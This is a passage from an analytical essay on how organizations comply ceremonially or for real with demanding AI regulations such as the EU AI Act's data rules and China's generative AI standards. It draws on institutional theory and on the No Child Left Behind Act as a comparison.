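The paper considers four ways to deal with the conflict and finds a weakness in each. An organization can resist the rule and point to its own efficiency, but it may be unable to document that efficiency, and it loses the support that conformity brings. It can follow the rule rigidly and cut its outside ties, but people will eventually notice that it can't handle ordinary business. A developer that trained only on text its own staff had read might end up in a similar position. The organization can cynically admit that its official structure doesn't fit the work, but it then denies that the rule is valid and damages its own legitimacy. Or it can promise reform, but it then concedes that its present structure is inadequate.

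Meyer and Rowan were perhaps too quick to reject admission as a solution. The Apertus developers openly admitted that some of their safeguards were missing, and the canton of Ticino still chose the model. Apertus comes from public institutions, and the same candor might do more harm to a company with shareholders. But the Apertus team admitted particular shortfalls without dismissing the rules behind them, and none of the paper's four solutions covers that.

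The stable solution, according to the paper, is decoupling. The organization keeps the official structure and loosens its connection to daily work. Managers who enforced the structure strictly and measured the results would only create a public record of "inefficiency and inconsistency". An outsider could look for several signs of decoupling:

- Managers delegate work to professionals and do not examine it closely.
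- Goals become vague, or describe an activity instead of a result. Hospitals promise to treat patients, for instance, and do not promise to cure them.
- Data on results disappear or stay out of sight. Hospitals try to ignore cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.
- Inspection continues, but as a ceremony.
- Organizations in the same industry have similar formal structures, while their actual practices vary a lot.

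A decoupled organization can still run smoothly through what the paper calls "the logic of confidence and good faith". People assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly and overlook signs that they aren't. They solve problems informally, sometimes by breaking the official rules. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and governments also tend to accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because an inspection would imply distrust and might uncover something damaging.

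Meyer and Rowan called the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent" and thought it might be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts under rules that don't fit the job. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations are good or bad for society overall. Their defense fits a privacy team that believes in its procedures and works hard at them, but it is much harder to apply to a company that certifies a result it knows it has not achieved.

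Decoupling is also more likely where customers can't easily judge a product, because success there tends to depend more on confidence than on efficiency. The paper contrasts cars, which buyers and governments can inspect one by one, with high school graduates, who are harder to declare legally defective. AI developers probably face both situations. A customer can often tell within minutes whether a model writes working code, so developers have good reason to measure that closely. But customers can't see how many errors the training data contain, or whether a deletion request changed the model.

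### Policies that people carry out and that fail anyway

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does little for its stated goal. They argued that researchers had mostly studied the first kind, which was the wrong focus, and they considered the second the more common and more consequential problem by then.

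Which gap to expect depends partly on whether outsiders check on an organization. A company can easily ignore its own policy if nobody looks. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a systematic review by Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), describes how growing monitoring pushes organizations to implement policies that they first adopted for show. The organizations may still miss the goal. In one case the review cites, the partners in a research consortium put substantial resources into a joint project that failed to achieve what they intended. In another, the UK police service adopted part-time working but saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts.

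Means-ends decoupling is most likely in opaque fields, where observers have trouble seeing what organizations do, working out what causes what, and measuring results (Wijen, 2014, *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*). Web-scale training is opaque in all three ways. Many developers keep their data secret, a false answer can rarely be traced to particular pages, and no test can confirm that an approximate deletion worked.

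Wijen also argues that standard setters can prevent purely symbolic adoption by writing concrete, uniform rules with strong incentives, but that such rules leave less room for judgment and suit complicated, varied situations badly. Reducing policy-practice decoupling can therefore make means-ends decoupling worse. Suppose a regulator required every developer to inspect 4,000 random training documents. An auditor could easily confirm that the inspection took place. But even if the sample were perfectly clean, the collection could still contain millions of faulty documents, and the staff who read the sample would have had less time for the sources most likely to cause harm.

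This trade-off is a plausible hypothesis rather than a finding, because Wijen's paper is conceptual. Its examples are voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for fish and timber, and studies of what those standards achieve have found anything from clear benefits to none. Wijen thinks standard setters can reduce the trade-off but not remove it, for example by encouraging companies to adopt the underlying goal as their own and by allowing different rules in different niches.

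Bromley and Powell name three consequences of means-ends decoupling. When organizations try to monitor and evaluate work whose connection to the goal is unclear, their internal structure grows more complex, they are perpetually reforming, and they often divert resources from core goals. An AI developer might set up a data quality office, replace its checklist every year because nobody can tell whether the last one worked, and use engineers' time that could have gone into better filters. Meyer and Rowan considered promising reform self-defeating, but the developer would then be doing it permanently.

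Inspection can also become a ceremony, even when everyone involved works hard at it. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Power (1997) described how auditing in Britain and North America had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Auditors often cannot judge the work itself, so they examine the organization's own system for controlling it, and the organization learns to produce the records auditors need. An auditor could confirm that a developer had logged every deletion request and closed each one on time, and still not know whether the model could repeat the deleted information.

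In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, a commentary on Wijen, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) questioned whether all this belongs in one theory. The question is fair, since many policies fail because the problem is hard, and explaining that doesn't require a theory of legitimacy. The idea of means-ends decoupling is useful mainly for explaining why an organization keeps following a policy after learning that the policy does little, when the reason is that outsiders reward compliance.

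### Which organizations decouple

Organizations have more choices than the 1977 paper allowed for. In *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), Christine Oliver arranged them from passive to active: acquiescence, compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation. Decoupling is one kind of avoidance, and leaving the market is another. A developer that negotiates a partial standard is compromising, one that challenges the rule in court is defying it, and one that tries to influence how officials define compliance is using manipulation. Lauren Edelman's thesis of legal endogeneity describes a subtler version of manipulation, in which officials come to accept companies' own structures as compliance. George and colleagues (2006), who extended Oliver's model to include how decision makers think about risk, note that she drew on resource dependence, the idea that organizations respond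 to whoever controls what they need. On that view, a developer that depends on European customers should pay more attention to EU rules than one that could do without those customers.

Studies of ordinary companies show that decoupling can happen even when a rule isn't difficult to follow. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, followed large American corporations over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Many had announced programs to buy back their own shares, at a time when companies were under pressure to show that someone was controlling their managers. Some bought the shares and others didn't, even though a corporation with enough cash can buy its own shares whenever it likes. Companies were less likely to follow through when top executives had power over the board, and when the people in charge knew from experience or from contacts at other firms that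 a company could get away with it.

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Managers who knew much more than outsiders could see tended to decouple deliberately, in line with their own interests. Where outsiders' demands conflicted, decoupling tended to emerge unplanned, as managers disagreed about what to do. An AI rule that developers cannot meet could easily produce both situations, because outsiders can't inspect the training data and some legal duties conflict. The resulting policies might look the same on paper, so researchers would probably need interviews to tell deliberate faking from unplanned decoupling.

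A single company may show both kinds of decoupling. Hasle and co-authors studied four major Greenlandic companies and found policy-practice decoupling among top managers and means-ends decoupling at local workplaces. Both concerned the same priority, improving working conditions. In an AI company, executives might neglect a promise about data protection while engineers faithfully run a filter that achieves little.

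Organizations sometimes do more than they say. Brandtner (2021) compared nonprofits' survey answers with about five million words from their websites. Professional staff and evaluation kept organizations from exaggerating their use of management practices, but ratings led some to play those practices down. Developers could have a similar incentive if a detailed account of their data would help people sue them. A thin public document is therefore weak evidence that the company does nothing internally.

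### When ceremony becomes practice

Decoupling can end. Researchers call it recoupling when an organization starts to follow a policy it had adopted for show.

*From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik's study of a government agency in a post-communist country, describes how ceremonial compliance can become real from within. The agency officially adopted a new method of allocating its budget, but officials continued to distribute money much as before. To maintain the official method, the agency hired people who understood it. Many of them believed in the method, and as they gained numbers and influence, the agency began to base real decisions on it.

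Recoupling, or closing the gap between policy and practice, can also be painful. For *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett spent two years observing an American elementary school where teachers had long worked with little supervision, despite official talk of accountability. A new principal began to enforce accountability in the classroom. Teachers lost their sense of what was expected of them and how to do their jobs well, and conflict followed. An evaluation of the policy on paper would have missed these effects.

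Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, provide the best quantitative evidence on when organizations keep commitments to regulate themselves. Using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, they tested whether compliance improved at facilities that had committed to finding and correcting their own violations under an Environmental Protection Agency program. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

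The facilities chose whether to make the commitment, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of managers they had. All three studies also concern policies that people could carry out. Committed staff and close supervision could make an AI company follow its deletion procedure faithfully, but they wouldn't make an ineffective procedure work. When a rule can't be met, recoupling may therefore only turn policy-practice decoupling into means-ends decoupling, unless the new staff also find a better method or persuade regulators to change the rule.

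### Predictions for an unmeetable technical rule

Suppose a law required developers to remove every trace of a person's data from a finished model, promptly and on request. No developer could fully comply, so a real effort would mean doing what is possible and telling the truth about the rest. The theory and the evidence above suggest that such an effort would differ from ceremonial compliance in the following ways.

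| What to look at | Policy-practice decoupling | Means-ends decoupling | Real effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | General promises with no method or figures, in wording close to competitors' | Detailed procedures, logs and certificates, with little about the model's behavior | The method, its test results and its known failures, with revisions when the method changes |
| Staffing | A privacy office with no say over training; engineers' duties stay the same | A growing compliance staff, and engineers who carry out the prescribed steps | Engineers with time and computing power to work on deletion, and someone who can delay a release |
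| Measurements | None, or none that managers ask to see | Counts of activity, such as requests closed and average days taken | Attempts to recover the deleted information, some of them by outsiders |
| Response to closer inspection | The company starts to follow its procedure, or looks for a way to avoid inspection | More records, with the same results | More outside testing, with few changes to daily work |
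| Response to a better method | No change | Adoption once auditors ask for it | A trial soon after publication, and an explanation if the company rejects it |

Measurements should be the most informative row, because nearly every company will have a policy, whether or not it means to follow it. Suppose that 95% of sincere developers and 90% of ceremonial ones publish a deletion policy. An observer who starts with even odds should raise the probability that a developer is sincere only to 51% after seeing its policy. Now suppose that 40% of sincere developers and 5% of ceremonial ones publish tests showing that some deletions failed. Seeing those tests instead should raise the probability to 89%. These percentages are invented, but the gap between them reflects a real difference, since a developer risks more by publishing a failure than by publishing a policy.

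Comparing a developer's different tests would also help. If it runs hundreds of tests on a model's coding ability and none on deletion, it knows how to measure what it cares about. Useful tests of deletion already exist, which makes the contrast stronger evidence than it would be otherwise.

The theory also predicts that developers' documents across the industry will grow more alike after a rule takes effect, while their engineering practices remain different. It predicts that regulators who cannot test the result will accept the documents instead. If Short and Toffel's findings carry over to AI, closer supervision should improve the parts of compliance that an inspector can see, such as response times and records of data sources, more than it improves deletion itself.

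### What would count against the theory

A determined supporter could make the theory fit almost anything. If a company does nothing, that is policy-practice decoupling. If it does something useless, that is means-ends decoupling, and if it succeeds, ceremonial compliance has become real. Researchers can also choose their cases badly. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses critics' complaint that his earlier work tended to "sample on the dependent variable", or select cases because they showed the expected outcome. A fair test would choose a list of demanding rules and include every company subject to them, before anyone knew how the companies had responded.

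Meyer and Rowan predict that organizations avoid measuring their shortfalls because such measurements threaten their legitimacy. Their central mechanism would look wrong for AI if most developers facing an unmeetable rule measured their shortfall, published it and kept their customers and funding. One candid project is not enough to refute it. The mechanism would also look wrong if impressive compliance documents brought no benefit, so that companies with them faced just as many inspections and found it just as hard to win contracts as companies without them.

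The role of impossibility needs a separate test, because Westphal and Zajac found decoupling where compliance was easy. The same company's response to two duties under the same law would be a good comparison. A developer can keep an up-to-date list of its data sources, for example, but cannot prove that it has removed a person's data without retraining. If it neglects both duties equally, impossibility probably has little to do with it, and cost or indifference is a better explanation. If it keeps a careful list and produces only vague promises about removal, the unmeetable rule is a more likely cause. (The two duties should carry similar penalties and cost similar amounts, or the comparison will mostly reflect those.)

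Another test is what companies do once compliance becomes feasible. If someone invented a cheap and verifiable method of deletion, companies whose only obstacle was technical should adopt it fairly soon, perhaps within one or two model releases. If companies still hadn't adopted it years later, there would have to be some other cause. Lawmakers can create a similar test by softening a rule, as they did when they added "to the best extent possible" to Article 10. Developers who had held back only because they couldn't meet the original standard should then start to measure and improve their data, while those who wanted only to appear compliant should mostly edit their documents.

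## How the meaning of a demanding rule gets settled

Legislators choose a rule's words, but other people decide much of what those words require. Committees write technical standards, companies pick interpretations, and regulators and courts accept or reject the results. The EU's demand for error-free data and China's demand for truthful chatbots were both impossible to meet as drafted. In each case, officials softened the draft before it took effect, then left the details to a standards committee in which regulated companies take part.

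### Europe: from "free of errors" to a technical standard

Even in 2021, the demand in Article 10 was less absolute than it looked, because a recital in the same proposal called for data that were "sufficiently" free of errors, given the system's purpose. A recital cannot override an article, so the EU's two legislative bodies, the Parliament and the Council (which represents national governments), each rewrote the article.

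| Version | What the data sets had to be |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Relevant, representative, free of errors and complete |
| Council, December 2022 | Relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Relevant, sufficiently representative, "appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible for the purpose |
| Final Act, 2024 | Relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the purpose |

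Parliament's version would have been the easiest to check, because an auditor could ask who vetted the data and how. The final text mostly follows the Council on errors, so an auditor would have to judge how few errors the provider could have achieved, which is harder.

Two smaller changes also matter. The final Act dropped the word "prior" from the duty to assess how much data a system needs, so a developer can revise its estimate after testing. This removes much of the difficulty that Liza identified. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's site, providers must also identify gaps in their data "that prevent compliance with this Regulation" and work out how to address them, so the legislators evidently expected imperfect data.

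Article 15 changed less. The proposal required systems to be "resilient", without qualification, against both errors and attacks, and the legislators softened only the part about errors. They also expanded the security measures, which in the proposal were meant to prevent and control attacks, where appropriate, to include detecting, responding to and resolving them. A provider has to resolve an attack only when prevention has failed, so this addition supports the milder reading of "resilient". Article 8 also supports it, because it requires providers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account when meeting all these requirements.

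None of this specifies what an engineer should test, so the EU relies on harmonized standards. The European Commission asks two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed specifications, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them for national standards bodies to comment and vote on. As the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission then reviews each published standard. If the standard accurately reflects the law, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. This gives it a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. Companies may comply in another way, but they must then demonstrate compliance themselves.

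By July 2026 the committee had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. One of the published standards, EN 18286, covers quality management systems, a company's own procedures for complying with the Act. The standards on datasets, bias and cybersecurity were still drafts. No title on the sheet's list of the committee's major standards mentions robustness, though a separate international committee has published a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. So the committee finished its standard on procedures before those on data or system behavior. That order fits Power's account of auditing, but procedures are also easier to standardize, since companies have had quality management systems for decades.

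The drafts give some idea of what the legal terms will come to mean. According to its online listing, CEN and CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organizational measure adequately achieves a given aim related to vulnerabilities. If the final standard keeps that wording, "resilient" will mean roughly that the provider took adequate measures against known kinds of weakness. The draft was due to go out for national comment in August 2025 but went out in May 2026. Publication is listed for January 2027.

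The work on data began with less to build on. Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for Article 10, outlined a bias standard with sections on assessing bias in datasets and reducing it in raw data and annotations. Beside the section on how to measure bias, he wrote "help welcomed". He also asked for more input, especially on dataset governance.

In autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work by skipping the final vote on any draft that wins enough support when national bodies comment on it, and leaving the comments for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They called this exceptional and temporary. According to an issue of the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, small groups of experts who were already active would also finish delayed drafts. Another issue (2025) reports that the Commission assesses every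 standard it has requested before the comment stage. This is a real check on the committee, but an objection from a small national body or a civil society group may now take effect only after companies have built their systems around the first version.

The committee's membership matters more under these conditions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in early 2025 that more than half of the members worked for companies or consultancies. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, concerned the committee's transparency and its mix of experts. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

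### China: from "true and accurate" to a sample of 4,000

China moved much faster. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). AI-generated content "shall be true and accurate", and providers had to be able to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data. If someone found forbidden output, the provider had three months to prevent the model from generating it again, through further training or similar methods. A provider that refused to correct a violation faced suspension and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000).

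Developers could not have reliably met the demands for true content and permanent fixes, and the final rules dropped both. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August, require providers to take "effective measures" to increase the accuracy of output and the quality of training data. Providers must still correct a model that produces illegal content, but they have no fixed deadline. The rules set no fines of their own, although other laws still allow penalties.

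Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as a change from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. They consider the draft's demand about training data "practically impossible" to meet because developers rely so heavily on internet data. They also think feedback from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime, and from research institutes, probably influenced the final text. The companies' interests and the technical facts both favored the revision, so we can't tell from the revision alone which persuaded the officials.

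"Effective measures" is as vague as "the best extent possible". TC260, a Chinese standards committee on cybersecurity, supplied numbers in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a recommended national standard that the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in April 2025 and that took effect that November. The numbers below are the same in both documents, but the later one moved most of them to an appendix marked "for reference". An item is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to age discrimination and copyright infringement.

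| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random, no size given | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | Main text |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | Appendix |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | Appendix |
| Model output | 1,000 test questions | 90% acceptable | Pass mark in main text, sample size in appendix |
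| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% | Appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% | Appendix |

These are demanding tests that a developer can pass or fail. The hand check allows 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. If the same share held across 10 billion documents, 400 million would be bad. But the 2024 document also required providers to "thoroughly filter out all illegal and unhealthy information" from training data. A company could meet the 96% standard and still fall far short of that requirement. The 2025 standard resolves the contradiction by moving the word "all". It requires that "all training data shall be filtered", which a company can do and an auditor can confirm.

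The software check is weaker than its 98% pass mark suggests. A company removes bad material with keyword lists and classifiers, and the assessor may use the same kinds of tools to look for what remains. If both use the same classifier, the data will pass almost automatically, because the classifier will miss the same material it missed the first time. The hand check doesn't have this problem.

The original demand for truth has almost disappeared. "False and harmful information" is one of the 31 risks, so a harmless falsehood doesn't count against a model under that heading. Statements that grossly contradict common scientific knowledge count separately, but mainly for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. For general accuracy, the appendix to the 2025 standard tells assessors to check whether the company's technical documents include measures to improve it,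 but doesn't require them to test the model with factual questions.

The 2025 standard moved in the other direction on personal information. Its appendix calls for another random sample of at least 4,000 training items. Every item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or meet another legal condition, with no allowance for failures. If one document in a thousand broke this rule, a sample of 4,000 would contain no violations only about 2% of the time. Far more than one web page in a thousand contains names, so nobody could pass with web-scale data if consent were the only basis. But China's privacy law also allows reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public. Whether the check is routine or impossible to pass will probably depend on how broadly officials read that exception. The American translators of the standard doubt that its stricter measures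 are enforceable, given how intensely Chinese AI companies compete.

Companies including Baidu and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft both documents, along with universities and government bodies, and DeepSeek joined them for the 2025 version. Under the 2024 document, a provider could also assess itself, with at least three responsible people signing the report, or fewer if someone signed in more than one capacity. It could report that it met the requirements only in part, and it could record that it did not conform to a requirement if it explained why and set out a plan. This gave honest companies a way to admit a shortfall, though it would help only if regulators still let them offer their services.

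### How a company's response becomes the meaning of the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying what happens after an ambiguous law takes effect. Her main example was Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination in employment without defining it. Judges usually imagine that law comes from outside organizations and that organizations then obey or disobey it. Edelman argued that law is partly endogenous, meaning that the organizations it regulates help to produce its content. Her book *Working Law* (2016) describes the process in six stages:

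1. Legislators pass a law with ambiguous terms.
2. Personnel managers and lawyers tell employers what the law demands, often exaggerating the risk of lawsuits.
3. Employers copy one another's visible responses, such as antidiscrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures, and they may or may not reduce discrimination.
4. The managers who run these structures fold legal ideas into ordinary management. A complaint about discrimination might become a personality clash for someone to smooth over.
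5. People use the structures in disputes. Employees may complain internally and never sue, while employers' lawyers present the procedure as evidence of fairness.
6. Judges accept the structures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they work.

Edelman gathered evidence on separate parts of this sequence. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she used a survey of 346 organizations to trace when they created equal opportunity offices and rules. Those closer to government tended to act sooner. In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger showed that personnel journals were promoting grievance procedures as a defense against lawsuits before courts had given the idea much support. Courts later accepted it. In 1998 the US Supreme Court held that an employer could defend itself against some claims of sexual harassment by a supervisor if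 it had taken reasonable care and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures it provided. In practice, reasonable care usually means having a complaints procedure.

The best evidence on judges comes from *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011), which analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. The study recorded whether judges mentioned an employer's structures, treated them as relevant, or deferred to them, that is, inferred fair treatment from a structure without examining whether it was adequate. Deference increased over time and was most likely when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal theory required judges to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motives.

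That last finding matters most for AI, because no judge can observe the error rate of a web-scale dataset or the trace of one person in a model. However, most disputes settle before a judge writes an opinion, so some of the trend could reflect changes in which cases reached that point. Edelman's work also concerns ambiguous duties rather than impossible ones, since employers could have stopped discriminating. And some of the structures worked. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to bring women and Black men into management, but making particular staff or committees responsible for diversity had broader effects. Knowing which kind of structure an employer had would therefore have been useful to a judge.

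The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws use terms such as "reasonable" security and data protection "by design", which engineers can't apply directly. Companies therefore turn to compliance staff and to vendors that sell impact assessment templates, consent tools, training and audits. Waldman argued that these staff and vendors tend to see the law as a way to reduce corporate risk, and that their products come to define what the law means in practice. A company may complete every assessment and still collect as much data as before.

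Facebook's case shows both the danger and a limit to the theory. A 2012 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to have an outside assessor review its privacy controls every two years. PwC judged them effective for the period from February 2015 to February 2017, during which Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But the FTC did not defer to the assessments, and fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. Privacy law offers plenty of evidence for the early stages of Edelman's theory, but less for the last stage.

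The AI Act may encourage the kind of outsourcing that Waldman described. Under one of its recitals, providers can use third parties that offer certified compliance services for data governance, as long as the Act's data requirements are actually met. A small company that has never seen its model's training text may have few other options.

### Picking a reading and rearranging the facts

A company engages in strategic interpretation when it accepts that a rule applies but picks the defensible meaning that costs least to comply with. For instance, the provider of a hiring tool might decide that its "training data" means only the few thousand job applications it used to adapt a language model, and not the web text used to train that model originally. The dataset is then small enough to check by hand.

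A company can also change the facts so that less of the law applies. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call this "avoision" if the conduct complies with the letter of the law, defeats its intent and makes economic sense. They cite some cost estimates as high as €400,000 for bringing one system or model into compliance with the AI Act, so companies have a considerable incentive to try it. They sort the possible tactics into three tiers.

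Some tactics take a product outside the Act's scope. A company could run its model outside the EU and have a person there use the output to make decisions about people in the EU. It could then argue that only the human's decision reached the EU, not the AI's output. The Act's drafters partly foresaw this, and a recital extends the law to output intended for use in the EU, but it is arguable whether the human's decision counts as such output.

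Other tactics rely on exemptions. The Act does not cover systems and models developed solely for scientific research, although lawyers dispute how far the exemption reaches. A company could label commercial work as research and publish nothing useful. Yew and her co-authors cite a precedent in Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from international whaling rules.

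A company that cannot escape the Act may be able to move into a category with lighter duties. For example, a developer could use a model above the computing threshold for systemic risk to train a smaller one below it that performs almost as well. Chrysler did something similar in 2001 by designing a small car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

The evidence that AI companies do any of this is thin. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the AI Act, which is why so many of their examples come from other industries. They add that courts might reject some of the tactics, and that loopholes sometimes lead to useful inventions. Their taxonomy is most useful as a list of things to look for. It also leaves out lobbying and standard setting, which gave companies a chance to influence the rules on data in both Europe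 and China.

### A duty of care, or a rule that companies define for themselves

The phrase "to the best extent possible" looks quite ordinary to a lawyer. British employers, for example, must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means weighing a risk against the cost of removing it. An employer accused of a breach has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The European Commission sued the UK, arguing that EU law demanded more, but the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007.

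A duty of care can also be stricter than an industry's habits. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. On this view, Europe's legislators simply repaired a badly drafted rule. Developers don't have to pretend that web data are perfect, but they must do what a careful developer would do, and a court can find that the whole industry does too little.

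The word "possible" sets no limit on cost. Taken literally, the rule would require a provider to keep hiring people to read its data for as long as it could afford them. Someone has to decide how much effort is enough, and many of the people drafting that decision work for the companies that would pay for the effort. Under Article 43, providers also assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists. The judges Edelman studied took decades to start treating companies' structures as compliance. The presumption of conformity requires similar treatment from the start, with the important difference that the Commission reviews each standard first and anyone can try to rebut the presumption.

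Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were mainly a delay, "more cosmetic than real". The amendments did leave the central sentence of Article 10 unchanged. If companies fully controlled what the law means, they would probably have obtained more than a delay.

The text of the European data standard should settle part of this disagreement. If it only requires each provider to set suitable quality criteria and document them, providers will be defining their own compliance. If it requires a provider to have outsiders inspect a sample and report the error rate, a provider with good documentation but poor data could fail. The standard would need to define some result as failure, but that result could vary by use, since a tool that ranks job applicants and one that grades essays can tolerate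 different errors.

Another sign of a real duty of care is that its requirements tighten as methods improve, since the best that anyone can do in 2030 should be better than in 2027. China's pass marks did not change between February 2024 and April 2025, although models improved a great deal. Pass marks meant to track the best achievable result would probably have risen, though fourteen months is a short period and officials may have wanted stability.

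The most direct test is how authorities treat a company with complete paperwork and bad data. Researchers could apply Edelman's categories to decisions under the AI Act by recording whether officials merely mention a company's procedures, treat them as relevant, or accept them without checking the system. They will have to wait until the high-risk duties apply and cases accumulate.

China's standards require assessors to test a model for politically forbidden content, but for general accuracy they only check the company's documents. Technical difficulty doesn't explain the difference, since developers routinely measure accuracy with short factual questions, and the committee could have set a pass mark below 100% for those, as it did for forbidden content. The same vague phrase, "effective measures", could have supported a real test of accuracy, but probably neither the officials nor the companies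 wanted one badly enough.

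## School statistics: the demand that every pupil be proficient by 2014

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required every American state to bring all its pupils to a "proficient" level in reading and mathematics by the 2013–14 school year. Each of the fifty states wrote its own rules for measuring progress toward that target, as the committees drafting AI standards are now doing. Researchers could check the results against a separate national exam that carried no consequences for schools.

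### One target and fifty sets of rules

*Fifty Ways to Leave a Child Behind* (Davidson, Reback and colleagues, 2013) describes how the law worked in its first three years. Each state tested pupils in both subjects and set yearly targets for the share who had to pass, rising to 100% in 2014. States usually set the first target at the 2002 pass rate of a school near the bottom of the state's ranking, with about a fifth of pupils in schools below it.

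A school made "adequate yearly progress" only if the school as a whole and every subgroup met the target in both subjects. The subgroups were pupils from low-income families, pupils with disabilities, pupils with limited English, and racial and ethnic groups. At least 95% of each group also had to take the tests, which stopped schools from keeping weak pupils at home on test day. A school with ten targets and a 95% chance of meeting each would pass only about 60% of the time, if the results were independent of one another. Large, diverse schools had more targets to meet, so they were more likely to fail than small, uniform ones.

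The sanctions applied to schools that received federal money for poor pupils through the Title I program, and they grew heavier each year a school failed. After two years, pupils could transfer to another school in the district. After three, poor pupils could get free tutoring. A school that kept failing could lose its principal or close.

But the states chose the exam and the passing score, so the target was not strictly impossible. A state could set the score so low that everyone passed. The target covered nearly all pupils with disabilities, and no known way of teaching would have got every pupil past a meaningful passing score. It was easier for a state to move toward 100% by changing what counted as reaching the target than by improving its schools.

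### Passing below the target

The most powerful device was the confidence interval, which lowered the target to allow for chance in small groups. The usual formula for the allowance is z × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the target, n is the number of pupils tested, and z is 2.33 for the widest interval states used, which they called 99%. Alaska's target for English in 2003 was 64%. For a group of 20 pupils, the allowance was 25 percentage points, so the group needed only 39%, or eight passing pupils instead of thirteen. For a group of 200, the allowance would have been about 8 points.

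In *The Pangloss Index*, a think-tank report very critical of the states, Carey (2007) objects that confidence intervals are meant for opinion polls, which question a sample, whereas schools tested everybody. The states replied that one year's pupils are a sample of all those who might attend. That argument is better than Carey allows, since a group of 20 can do badly one year through no fault of the school. But it doesn't explain why states gave the benefit of the doubt only to schools below the target, or why 23 states chose the widest interval.

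If a state calculates the allowance from the target, it shrinks to zero as the target rises to 100%, because p(1 − p) is then zero. If the state uses the group's own pass rate instead, a group with 16 of 20 pupils passing still meets the 100% target.

Under "safe harbor", a group that missed the target could still pass if the share of pupils failing had dropped by a tenth since the year before. This is a sensible rule for a weak school that is improving, but Louisiana added a 99% confidence interval to it. At McDonogh Elementary School #7 in New Orleans, 20% of fourth graders passed English in 2002, so safe harbor required 28% the next year. The interval lowered the requirement to 7%. The pass rate fell to 16.1%, but the school still made adequate yearly progress.

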